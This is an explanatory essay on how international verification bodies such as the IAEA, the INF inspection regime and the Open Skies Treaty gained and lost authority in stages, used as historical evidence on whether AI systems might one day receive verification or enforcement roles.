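# Stepwise expansion of international verification authority, and whether it is a model for AI enforcement

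## What verification authority is and how it can grow

Verification authority is the legal power an inspecting body has to check whether states keep an agreement. It determines which activities the body may cover, which sites it may enter, what evidence it may collect, what conclusions it may draw and what responses it may trigger. Some inspecting bodies began with little authority and gained more in stages. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes do not supply weapons programmes, started with individual reactors and later covered whole states. The Soviet Union at first refused on-site inspection but later accepted it.

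AI systems might gain verification authority in steps, as international inspectorates did. A system could start with a small role, such as sorting satellite images for human inspectors, and receive more power as its record grows. It could eventually become an AI enforcer, meaning an AI system with a formal role in finding breaches of an agreement or in triggering or carrying out the consequences. Whether states could extend authority to AI in this way depends on how inspectorates gained theirs, what states got in return and whether the arrangement lasted, so most of the evidence comes from history and law.

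### Monitoring, verification, judgement and enforcement

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. Suppose a state buys a research reactor and promises to use it only for peaceful purposes. A camera films the hall where the operator keeps the fuel, and a seal closes the fuel store. This collection of information is called monitoring. Once a year an inspector counts the fuel assemblies and compares the count with the operator's books and the footage. If two assemblies are missing, someone has to judge whether the gap is a bookkeeping mistake or a breach of the promise. Enforcement begins only when somebody imposes a consequence on the state, for instance when the supplier stops delivering fuel.

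Different people can hold these powers, and finding a breach does not guarantee action. Governments may have credible evidence of a breach and still do nothing, out of political expediency or because they cannot agree that it was intentional, according to *Coming to Terms with Security*, a 2003 handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). UNIDIR's standard for verification is a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough for others to respond. No system catches every violation, but even a moderate risk of detection deters some cheating.

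### Why reactors need inspectors

Many of the cases concern nuclear material, because power stations and bombs use the same substances. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and enrichment plants raise that share. Nearly all commercial reactors run on fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and anything above 20 per cent counts as highly enriched, according to the US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Weapon designers prefer more than 90 per cent.

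The physicist John Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that enriching uranium to 5 per cent, for reactor fuel, takes 71 per cent of the separation work needed to reach 90 per cent, which is bomb grade. By his figures, the centrifuges that serve one large power reactor could instead enrich enough uranium each year for about 15 bombs of a simple design.

Reactors also make plutonium. Uranium-238, which makes up nearly all the rest of the fuel, absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239 over hours and days. A reprocessing plant can then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel for use in other reactors or in weapons.

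An inspector who sees a running centrifuge plant learns little about its owner's intentions, so inspectors track the nuclear material instead. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) explains the agency's basic measure, the "significant quantity", the amount from which a state might be able to make one weapon. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency designed its inspections to detect the loss of one significant quantity from a facility, within a month if the material was already in separated form.

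### The IAEA and its reporting chain

States founded the IAEA in 1957 both to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to control it. All members sit in a General Conference, which meets once a year. A Board of Governors from 35 states makes most decisions between meetings. The IAEA's founding Statute gives each governor one vote and lets a simple majority decide most questions. Safeguards are the agency's measures for verifying that states do not use nuclear material and facilities for weapons.

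Most of the agency's inspection work comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), concluded in 1968 and in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them, and they accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five members that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states need not accept these safeguards, though each has voluntarily offered some facilities for inspection.

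Article XII.C of the Statute covers what happens when inspectors find a breach. They report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the case to all members and to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The Board itself can impose only mild penalties, by cutting off technical assistance and asking for the return of equipment and materials. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, and its decisions bind every UN member.

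In practice, each step involves more discretion than the Statute suggests. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, describes how inspectors first try to settle a discrepancy on the spot, how the head of the safeguards department decides what to report to the Director General, and how the Director General may talk to the government concerned before telling the Board anything. Since 2003 the agency's staff have not considered themselves obliged to use the word "non-compliance", which leaves that verdict to the Board. Member states have never agreed on a definition of the term. Findlay attributes this to governments knowing that the rules they write for others might one day apply to them. By 2015 the staff had reported eight states for violations. The Board declared six of them non-compliant (Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria) and made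 no such finding against Egypt and South Korea.

The recent dispute over Iran shows that a finding of non-compliance does not necessarily lead to enforcement. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, but needed a separate resolution to report the breach to the Security Council (The Express Tribune, 2026). It passed one nearly fifteen months later, on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. In the meantime, Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran had kept inspectors out of the damaged ones, saying that safe access was impossible. Russia and China, which can both veto Security Council action, voted against the resolution, so the Council is unlikely to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). When the Board took the same step in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some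 of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when Iran did not comply. The Board had no more formal power in 2006 than in 2026, but in 2006 the Council's permanent members were willing to let these measures pass.

### Five dimensions of authority

An inspectorate can be "stronger" in several separate ways, so it helps to divide verification authority into five dimensions. The right-hand column of the table shows how each applies to the comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard agreement for NPT members without nuclear weapons. It draws on the account by Carlson and colleagues.

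| Dimension | Question | Comprehensive safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What does the agreement cover? | All nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities |
| Access | Where may inspectors go? | Agreed "strategic points" on routine visits; undeclared places only in a special inspection, after consulting the state |
| Information | What may inspectors collect, and with which instruments? | Accounting records, measurements and samples, with cameras and seals as support |
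| Judgement | What may they conclude? | Staff state how much material is unaccounted for; the Board may find that the agency cannot rule out diversion to weapons |
| Consequence | What follows from a finding? | The Board may report the state to the Security Council and suspend assistance |

Small differences in wording or equipment can greatly change where a regime stands on any of these. On access, for example, some treaties allow a party to demand an inspection of another party that it suspects of cheating. Under what UNIDIR calls a "red light" rule, the inspection goes ahead unless the treaty's governing body votes to stop it. Under a "green light" rule, the inspection needs a vote in favour, so a hesitant majority can block it by not approving it.

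Verification rules can deliberately limit what inspectors learn. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors X-ray missile canisters to identify the type of missile inside, but only at a resolution too coarse to reveal how the missile worked.

The agency's authority to judge compliance depends heavily on the burden of proof. Comprehensive agreements are meant to detect the diversion of material for weapons "or for purposes unknown". Carlson and colleagues stress that, because of those last words, the agency does not have to prove that missing material went into a bomb, which it could almost never do.

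A regime's authority can also widen on one dimension while it narrows on another, so measuring scope alone can mislead. The Statute of 1957 gave inspectors generous access on paper, "at all times to all places and data" that their work required, but only for projects and facilities that states had chosen to submit. The system the Board approved for the NPT in 1971 extended the scope to all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, but narrowed routine access to agreed strategic points in facilities the state had declared. Fischer (2007), a South African diplomat who helped to draft the Statute and later worked for the agency, attributes these limits to West Germany, Japan and other states with large nuclear industries, which feared industrial espionage and unduly intrusive inspection. Fischer rightly calls the restrictions to declared plants and strategic points "crucial", because in 1991 it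 emerged that Iraq, an NPT member under safeguards, had been running an extensive weapons programme that the inspectors had missed.

### Consent and withdrawal

Inspectors have no general right to enter a country. UNIDIR points out that a verification system cannot legally verify a state that has not joined the treaty. Even IAEA membership is not enough to let inspectors in, because the agency applies safeguards only under an agreement to which the state itself is a party. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, have accepted safeguards only on particular facilities and materials.

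States often consent to verification because it is reciprocal. Each government wants to examine the others' affairs closely and can usually do so only by letting them examine its own just as closely.

Consent also limits later growth. An amendment to the IAEA's Statute needs approval by two-thirds of the members voting in the General Conference and then formal acceptance by two-thirds of all members. It then binds every member, including those that opposed it. But a member unwilling to accept an amendment may leave the agency by written notice, and since the Statute's first five years ended, any member may leave at any time. A state that leaves keeps its existing obligations under projects the agency supplied, but a majority that pushes too far still risks losing the states it most wants to inspect.

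The Security Council is the exception because it can impose disarmament and inspection on a state that has not agreed to either, as it did in Iraq in the 1990s through the UN Special Commission. Even this power rests indirectly on consent, since states agree to accept the Council's binding decisions when they join the United Nations. Any permanent member can veto its use, and the Council has rarely used it.

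### Inspection by rivals and inspection by an agency

Under mutual inspection, the parties to an agreement check one another. Under the INF Treaty, for example, American inspectors checked Soviet missile sites and Soviet inspectors checked American ones. Each government gathers its own evidence, draws its own conclusions and chooses its own response. Disputes go to a joint commission that meets in private, and if the two sides cannot agree there, no higher body can decide for them. The aggrieved party can accept the problem or take its own measures, including leaving the treaty.

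Under delegated inspection, an agency inspects on behalf of all the parties. The IAEA is the oldest of the large ones, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does comparable work for chemicals. Delegation spreads the cost and gives small states access to evidence they could not collect with their own satellites and laboratories. The agency also needs some independence from governments. The IAEA's Statute forbids its staff to take instructions from any outside source and commits members not to try to influence them. One drawback of treating all states equally is that the agency spends much of its effort on states that nobody suspects.

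Governments have delegated mostly the gathering and analysis of evidence. They have kept the formal verdict, which they reach through bodies such as the IAEA's Board, and many also use their own intelligence services to check the agency's work. Arrangements can also overlap. Argentina and Brazil run a joint inspectorate for their nuclear material, the IAEA inspects alongside it, and each of the two bodies can reach its own conclusions. An AI enforcer with a formal part in the verdict would therefore have a power that states have so far been slow to give even to human officials.

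### Whether authority works like a ratchet

A ratchet here is an expansion of authority that is hard to reverse. The idea matters equally to the hope that each grant of trust in AI enforcement will set the minimum for the next, and to the fear that states might hand over power and be unable to take it back.

There are reasons to expect inspection authority to work like a ratchet, expanding more easily than it contracts. Agencies have permanent staff and established procedures, and negotiators copy what has worked. The negotiators of START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic arms, could build on the INF Treaty's inspection system. In 1995 the members of the NPT extended that treaty indefinitely, which also extended their safeguards agreements.

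There are also reasons to doubt that verification authority expands step by step. States can leave treaties, and some of the monitoring rights in the INF and START treaties were time-limited from the outset. UNIDIR also observes that parties who come to trust each other may apply their verification rules less strictly, so a good record could lead to less inspection rather than more power for the inspector.

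We have to settle the matter by looking at historical cases rather than general considerations. For each case, we need to know which dimensions of authority widened, what caused the change, what the inspected states received in return, and what happened when one of them wanted to restore the old limits.

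## Soviet acceptance of on-site inspection, from Stockholm in 1986 to the INF Treaty

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors examine its armed forces. In Stockholm in September 1986, it agreed to short inspections of military exercises. Fifteen months later it signed the INF Treaty, which opened its missile bases to hundreds of inspections and placed a resident American team outside a missile factory.

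### Why Soviet leaders refused inspectors

Soviet leaders had not always objected to on-site inspection. In *Verification: the Soviet Stance*, two Soviet foreign ministry officials, Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), recall that Soviet diplomats proposed in 1928 on-site inspection of any state suspected of breaking a disarmament treaty, while the United States opposed being inspected by foreigners.

The two countries switched positions on inspection after 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. From 1946 to 1970, American negotiators insisted on some form of on-site inspection, according to a declassified history from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. Soviet negotiators usually replied that inspection before complete disarmament was an excuse for espionage.

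Moscow had a military reason for this position. A country with fewer weapons can protect them from a surprise attack by hiding them, and an inspector who records their location removes that protection. According to Kokeyev and Androsov, this is why Moscow rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual aerial photography. They also suspect that Western governments sometimes demanded inspection to stall talks.

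Much of the dispute was over whether disarmament or inspection should come first. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, American officials saw a promise to disarm without adequate control as an empty gesture, while Soviet officials saw checks on military activity without disarmament as spying. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed that all states disarm completely within four years and then give international inspectors free access. Two years later the Soviet Union endorsed "unrestricted access without veto" for inspectors, but only as part of a general disarmament programme that never began, so it did not have to admit them.

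### Satellites instead of inspectors

Satellites offered a way around the dispute. "National technical means" are the equipment, chiefly satellites, that a state uses to watch another state from outside its territory. According to SIPRI, the phrase first appeared in a treaty in 1972, when the two powers limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They verified that treaty and a companion agreement on offensive missiles without on-site inspection. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, as The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* explains. Both governments thus accepted that a rival would photograph their territory, as long as no inspectors entered it.

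Negotiators could make satellites more useful by adding rules for counting weapons, exchanges of data and bans on deliberate concealment. But satellites could not see inside factories, and few states owned satellites. Even the best equipment, according to Kokeyev and Androsov, could not settle every dispute over compliance. The Soviet Union kept refusing inspectors for about fifteen years after it reached nuclear parity with the United States, around 1970, though Kokeyev and Androsov concede that the refusal was "an anachronism" once it had parity.

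### The Stockholm Document

The first breakthrough concerned military exercises, which can disguise preparations for a surprise attack. In the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania had promised to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. On Soviet territory, the promise covered only a strip 250 kilometres deep. The same 35 states opened a conference in Stockholm in January 1984 to negotiate stronger measures, and within a week NATO's members proposed on-site inspection. Agreement became likely only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated that it would accept inspection.

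The *Document of The Stockholm Conference*, available in full from the U.S. Department of State, extended the rules to all Soviet territory west of the Urals. States had to announce a land exercise 42 days ahead if it involved at least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, organised as a division or at least two brigades or regiments. They also had to invite observers from all the other states if it involved at least 17,000 troops. They could hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops only if they had listed it in the previous year's calendar, and one of more than 75,000 only if they had given notice a year earlier still.

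A state could request an inspection if it doubted that another state was complying. Suppose Denmark suspected an unannounced exercise in the western Soviet Union. It would send Moscow its reasons and the coordinates of the area. Moscow had to agree within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request. It could dispute Denmark's reasons, but the dispute could not delay the visit. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to examine the area from the ground, the air or both. They could split into two groups and use their own maps, cameras, binoculars and dictaphones. Afterwards Denmark had to send its report to every participating state.

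The Stockholm agreement set tight limits on inspections. No state had to accept more than three a year, or more than one from the same country. Inspectors had no right to enter military installations, vehicles or ships. Robert Barry, the chief American negotiator, told a 1986 hearing of the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a US congressional body, that NATO had wanted to use aircraft from neutral states. The Eastern delegations refused, so the two sides had to agree on an aircraft for each inspection, and it could belong to the state under inspection.

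The Stockholm document was politically but not legally binding. It gave governments more access and information, but left each one to judge compliance and decide how to respond, with complaints raised only through diplomatic channels. Still, Barry called it the first East–West accord in which the Soviet Union accepted inspection of military activities on its territory. The Soviet Union had previously demanded that disarmament come before inspection, but this agreement allowed inspection without removing any weapons.

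Governments used the new right sparingly. They carried out five inspections in 1987, one of them American, according to Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993). By late April 1988 they had carried out nine in total without finding a violation. The Soviet Union and East Germany had made four of these and the United States and Britain five, a British defence minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1988).

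### Inspection under the INF Treaty

Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had to destroy 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The treaty provided for five kinds of on-site inspection.

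| Type | Purpose | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check each side's declared missiles and sites | 130 Soviet and 31 American sites, starting on 1 July 1988, within 60 days |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction of the missiles | At agreed elimination sites |
| Close-out | Confirm that a site has stopped all work on banned missiles | After the site's closure |
| Short-notice | Check that banned missiles have not returned | 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five |
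| Continuous monitoring | Watch what leaves one factory on each side | Up to 30 resident inspectors, for 3 to 13 years |

Harahan estimates that the treaty gave the two countries the right to more than 340 inspections in its first full year. American teams carried out 108 in the first six weeks, according to a Soviet official cited by the Federation of American Scientists. The Associated Press's *Soviets, Adhering to INF Treaty, Make Surprise Tour of U.S. Base* (1988) reports that the first Soviet short-notice team arrived at Rhein-Main Air Base in West Germany that September.

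The factory monitoring was meant to catch banned missiles that satellites could not distinguish from permitted ones. A plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned. It still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a longer range that looked much like the SS-20 from outside. According to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, the United States therefore pressed for a permanent team at the gate to check that no SS-20s were passed off as SS-25s. Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. The inspectors watched the gates day and night and patrolled the perimeter.

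Even inspections agreed between two superpowers could require other countries' consent. Many American missiles were based in Western Europe, so the United States needed a separate agreement with Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany before Soviet inspectors could inspect the sites there.

### Why the Soviet position changed

Kokeyev and Androsov credit the Soviet acceptance of on-site inspection to the new generation of politicians who came to power in 1985. They were officials of the government they were describing, so they had an interest in that account, but later research supports much of it. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, traces the decision to Gorbachev, his foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze and the Soviet negotiator in Stockholm. Shevardnadze had no diplomatic experience and gave his negotiators more freedom. Together the three overcame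 opposition from the KGB and the military.

Soviet policy on inspection did not change as soon as Gorbachev became leader. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons, with on-site inspection and any further verification that others wanted. But Hotta finds that Soviet diplomacy remained much the same for months afterwards, while the foreign ministry and the General Staff fought over what to concede.

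The nuclear accident at Chernobyl happened in April 1986, between Gorbachev's announcement and the concession at Stockholm. The Soviet government drew worldwide criticism for its secrecy about the accident. Hotta concludes that Chernobyl was not the decisive impetus for the concession. It may still have weakened the officials who defended secrecy.

Military considerations weighed both for and against Soviet acceptance. Parity made secrecy less valuable, but parity had existed since about 1970, so it cannot explain a change in 1986. The General Staff resisted concessions at Stockholm, yet its chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, had drafted the January abolition plan with a small group of colleagues. The INF Treaty also offered a clear military gain by removing American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes.

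Economic strain gave Gorbachev a reason to want arms cuts, and Western governments would not agree to cuts without inspection. This helps explain the INF Treaty better than it explains Stockholm, where the Soviet Union opened its territory to inspection without reducing its forces or saving money.

A good inspection record under the Stockholm rules cannot have persuaded Moscow to take the larger step of accepting intrusive missile inspections. Soviet leaders had already accepted these in principle around the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, as the chronology in The Aerospace Corporation's *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2021) indicates, and the Stockholm rules took effect only in January 1987. Barry did expect the first trial of inspection to help in designing checks for arms control, and Stockholm could also have helped by settling the argument inside the Soviet government.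 The change of leadership is the best-supported explanation, and the other motives probably mattered more because the new leaders were willing to act on them.

### American second thoughts

Americans had demanded inspection for decades with little risk of having to host inspectors themselves. Once Moscow began to agree, they had to consider letting Soviet officers into their own factories. *High stakes in INF verification*, a 1987 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that poorly drafted monitoring rules could compromise industrial secrets.

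One plan would have stationed six teams of 100 inspectors in each country. The teams would have had the right to enter any facility suspected of making banned weapons, in some cases at two hours' notice. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus*, some Senate Democrats reportedly considered blocking the treaty, partly because they thought its inspections were too intrusive. Frank Carlucci, a senior security official under Reagan, replied that it was too early to judge.

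The final treaty was more modest. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it allowed short-notice inspections only at designated sites, so neither side could search wherever it had suspicions. Because inspection was reciprocal, the United States, which had asked for more of it, now had reason to limit it. Reagan's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* presented protecting other American and allied facilities as one aim of the design. Kokeyev and Androsov noted with some satisfaction that countries that had once insisted on inspection were now asking for exemptions, and said that the Soviet Union would go as far as its partners would.

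### What became of the inspection rights

The INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect, although the ban on missiles had no end date. The United States later accused Russia of building and deploying a banned cruise missile, when neither country still had the right to inspect under the treaty. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

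Later treaties used some of the same methods. START I, in force from 1994 to 2009, extended inspection to long-range nuclear forces, and its *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* kept permanent monitoring at factories. New START, which replaced it in 2011, dropped the factory monitoring and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

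New START expired in February 2026, leaving Russia and the United States without a mutual limit on strategic arms for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of an informal promise to do nothing drastic for six months while talks went on. At the end of the six months, no dialogue was under way, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. China has little reason to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads while Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each, according to the Associated Press (*Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

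The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, as Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and their statement included no steps towards limiting weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). As of December 2026, no treaty gives American or Russian inspectors the right to enter the other country's nuclear missile bases.

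## The Open Skies Treaty, from the 1955 proposal to the withdrawals

The Open Skies Treaty lets its members photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft, and no member can declare any part of its territory off limits. The treaty had 34 members until the United States left in 2020. Russia left in 2021, and the treaty remains in force among the other 32.

### From Eisenhower's offer to a signed treaty

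In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union allow each other unlimited surveillance flights over their territory, hoping to reduce the fear of a surprise attack. The American public liked the idea, Bell and Wier write in *Open Skies Treaty* (2019), an article that argues for keeping the treaty. The Soviet Union, which relied on secrecy to protect its smaller arsenal, rejected the proposal as a plan for spying.

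President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in May 1989 and extended it to all of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. He presented it as a test of whether Moscow was serious about change. By then the Soviet Union had admitted American inspectors to its missile bases, but it still resisted opening its airspace. A Canadian military aircraft made a trial flight over Hungary in January 1990, a month before the two alliances began negotiating in Ottawa. In 1991 Hungary and Romania signed their own agreement to allow flights over each other's territory. The larger talks succeeded only after the Soviet Union broke up and a new Russian government agreed to open its whole territory. About two dozen states signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992.

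The treaty took almost ten years to enter into force. It needed 20 ratifications, including one from every state that had to accept eight or more flights a year, so any of the larger signatories could delay it. The United States ratified in December 1993. Russia and Belarus did not ratify until November 2001, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Open Skies*, and the treaty took effect on 1 January 2002.

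### One flight, from notice to photographs

In August 2017 a Russian Tupolev jet flew low over Washington, near the White House and the Pentagon, and took photographs with American permission. The full treaty text, in Global Affairs Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), prescribes each step of such a flight.

Every member must accept a certain number of flights a year. The original quotas were 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for Germany and 2 for Portugal. A member may not make more flights than it has to accept, and no single member may use more than half of another's quota. Members negotiate each autumn over who will fly where, according to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

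The visiting state must give at least 72 hours' notice before its team arrives. It tells the host roughly how far it wants to fly, but not yet where. The host has 24 hours to acknowledge the notice. To protect itself against hidden equipment, the host may insist that the visitors use an aircraft it supplies.

If the visitors bring their own aircraft, the host's specialists inspect it on arrival and, according to Bell and Wier, almost dismantle it. The aircraft type and its sensors must already have passed a certification open to every member.

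The visitors present their route at least 24 hours before take-off. It may pass over any point in the country, including airspace closed to other traffic. The aircraft may not circle a single point, and the maximum length of the route depends on the airfield, for example 4,900 kilometres from Washington's Dulles airport and 5,000 from Kubinka, near Moscow. The host has four hours to accept the route or ask for changes, which it may request only because of the weather, the condition of an airfield or a conflict with the treaty's rules. If they cannot agree within eight hours, the visitors may cancel without the flight counting against their quota.

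Monitors from the host country travel on the visitors' aircraft, normally two, plus an interpreter and one more monitor for each station from which the crew operates a sensor. The crew may not transmit images during the flight or intercept electronic signals.

The treaty allows four types of sensor and limits the ground resolution of each. Ground resolution is the smallest distance between two objects at which they still appear separate, so a larger number means a coarser picture.

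| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | When members could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Optical cameras | 30 centimetres | From 2002 |
| Video cameras | 30 centimetres | From 2002 |
| Infrared scanners | 50 centimetres | From 2006, or earlier if both sides agreed |
| Radar | 3 metres | From 2002 |

A resolution of 30 centimetres is enough to tell a tank from a truck. A camera records finer detail from lower down, so each one has a minimum height at which the crew may use it.

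After the flight, both sides watch as the crew seals the film or tape. The host receives a copy of all the images, and every member receives a report within seven days. Any member can buy copies of the images, as the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021) explains. This helps the smaller members, most of which have no observation equipment. They can also join another state's flight or borrow its aircraft.

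### What widened after 1992

The treaty opened each member's whole territory from the start, so access could hardly widen. The treaty expanded instead in the number of flights, the equipment on board and the membership.

Part of this growth followed a timetable in the treaty. Until the end of 2005, members had to accept only three-quarters of their full flight quota, and they could use infrared scanners only with the other side's agreement. Both limits then lapsed without new negotiations, because the negotiators had fixed the date in 1992 and had not made the second stage depend on good conduct in the first.

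Members were slow to use some of their new rights. In autumn 2021, nearly sixteen years after the infrared restriction lapsed, Germany was certifying a new Airbus A319. According to Fiorenza (2021), the German armed forces described it as the first observation aircraft of its type with an infrared sensor.

Eight more countries joined between 2002 and 2005: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden. Each new member opened its own territory and gained the right to observe the others.

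The treaty also had an easy procedure for updating its equipment. All members sit on the Open Skies Consultative Commission in Vienna, which decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. A formal amendment needs every member's approval and then domestic ratification, but the commission can admit new types of sensor, improve existing ones or redistribute flights without ratification. It has adopted more than 90 decisions, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*.

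The move from film to digital cameras showed how that veto worked. The treaty had required black-and-white film for optical cameras, and in 2010 a review conference asked members to consider the cost and technology of going digital. Russia was the first to switch, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation dates its first certified digital aircraft to 2014. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's timeline, *Treaty on Open Skies*, instead dates the first digital sensors to June 2016. The Center considers the change largely a replacement of film that added no new capabilities.

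Some American officials disagreed. In 2016 three Republican House committee chairmen urged President Obama to refuse the Russian equipment, and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that Russia might gain an unfair advantage by processing digital images. The Obama administration approved the equipment anyway. In September 2018 the Trump administration blocked the certification of a newer Russian aircraft with digital sensors, but later accepted that the aircraft and its sensors met the treaty's limits.

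Members fly the missions and interpret the images themselves, since the treaty never created an inspectorate. The commission may discuss whether a member is complying, but that member can block any conclusion, and the commission cannot impose penalties. The treaty also sets no limits on troops or weapons, so photographs of tanks cannot prove a breach of it. They can at most help members check compliance with other arms control agreements, a use the preamble mentions. Open Skies therefore shows states accepting more transparency over time, but offers little evidence that they would let an outside body judge or punish them.

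### Disputes over Kaliningrad and Georgia

The longest disputes were over how far aircraft could fly over Russia and how close they could fly to certain borders. One involved Kaliningrad, a small Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014, a Polish flight zigzagged across it and disrupted civilian air traffic. Russia then limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 kilometres. It had a practical reason, but the treaty contains no such limit.

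The other dispute was about a rule that keeps flights at least ten kilometres from the border of any state outside the treaty. Russia recognises Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent states, so it refused flights close to their borders with Russia. Most other countries consider both regions part of Georgia, which is a member of the treaty, so in their view the rule did not apply. Georgia could not accept the Russian position without treating part of its own territory as foreign. The dispute kept the members from agreeing on a schedule for 2018, and no regular flights took place that year.

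Without a body to settle such disputes, governments retaliated. The United States concluded that Russia was breaking the treaty, and in 2017 it announced limits on Russian flights over military sites in Hawaii and Alaska and stopped Russian crews from staying overnight at two American bases. Russia responded by barring American flights from starting at three airfields. Other members had their own sensitive areas, and in 2016 Turkey refused a Russian flight along the Syrian border.

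Talks resolved some complaints, including one about minimum flight heights over Chechnya. Bell and Wier argue that the remaining disputes never threatened the treaty's main benefit, because the overwhelming majority of Russian territory stayed open. By early 2019, the United States and its allies had flown over Russia more than 500 times. But at the 2020 review conference, Ukraine's foreign ministry complained that the area in which the treaty applied had been steadily shrinking, as Ukrinform's *MFA* reports.

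### Whether satellites had made the flights redundant

Some American critics thought the flights had become unnecessary because American satellites can take sharper pictures than the treaty allows. They added that allies could use images from the American government or from commercial companies. In 2014 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended delaying an upgrade of the American observation aircraft because satellite images were so easy to obtain. The two aircraft dated from the 1960s, and in 2017 the United States failed to complete about a third of its planned missions over Russia.

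Supporters replied that aircraft are harder to hide from than satellites. According to Bell and Wier, a country gets three to four days' warning of a satellite pass, enough time to move equipment, but learns the route of an Open Skies flight only 24 hours ahead. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the host knows at least 72 hours ahead that a team is coming and can start hiding equipment before it sees the route.

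The better argument for the flights is that members can share the images. Governments often keep satellite images secret to avoid revealing what their satellites can do. Every member can obtain the Open Skies images, and the observed state holds its own copy, so it can hardly dismiss them as forgeries. *Turbulence in arms control*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, counts 22 flights over Russian territory during the first phase of the war in Ukraine. In December 2018, after Russia attacked Ukrainian vessels near the Sea of Azov, the United States made a special flight over Ukraine at Ukraine's request, partly to show support in a way that a satellite could not.

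Two researchers at a Hamburg peace institute warned that most European members had no reconnaissance satellites and would lose important intelligence from the flights if the United States left (The Moscow Times, 2020). Many Western officials and analysts now value the treaty more for building trust than for gathering intelligence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Open Skies*.

The critics were largely right about American intelligence needs, but the Senate already knew in 1993 that American satellites were better, and it approved the treaty largely because European allies wanted the flights. Those allies can now also use commercial satellite images, as the IAEA does, but no monitors from the observed country can vouch for how those images were taken.

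### The American and Russian withdrawals

The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 22 May 2020. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited Russian violations, and the administration also accused Russia of using images from its treaty flights to plan possible strikes on critical infrastructure. Russia denied breaking the treaty. Eleven European governments acknowledged the problems with Russian compliance but regretted the American decision and said the treaty still worked.

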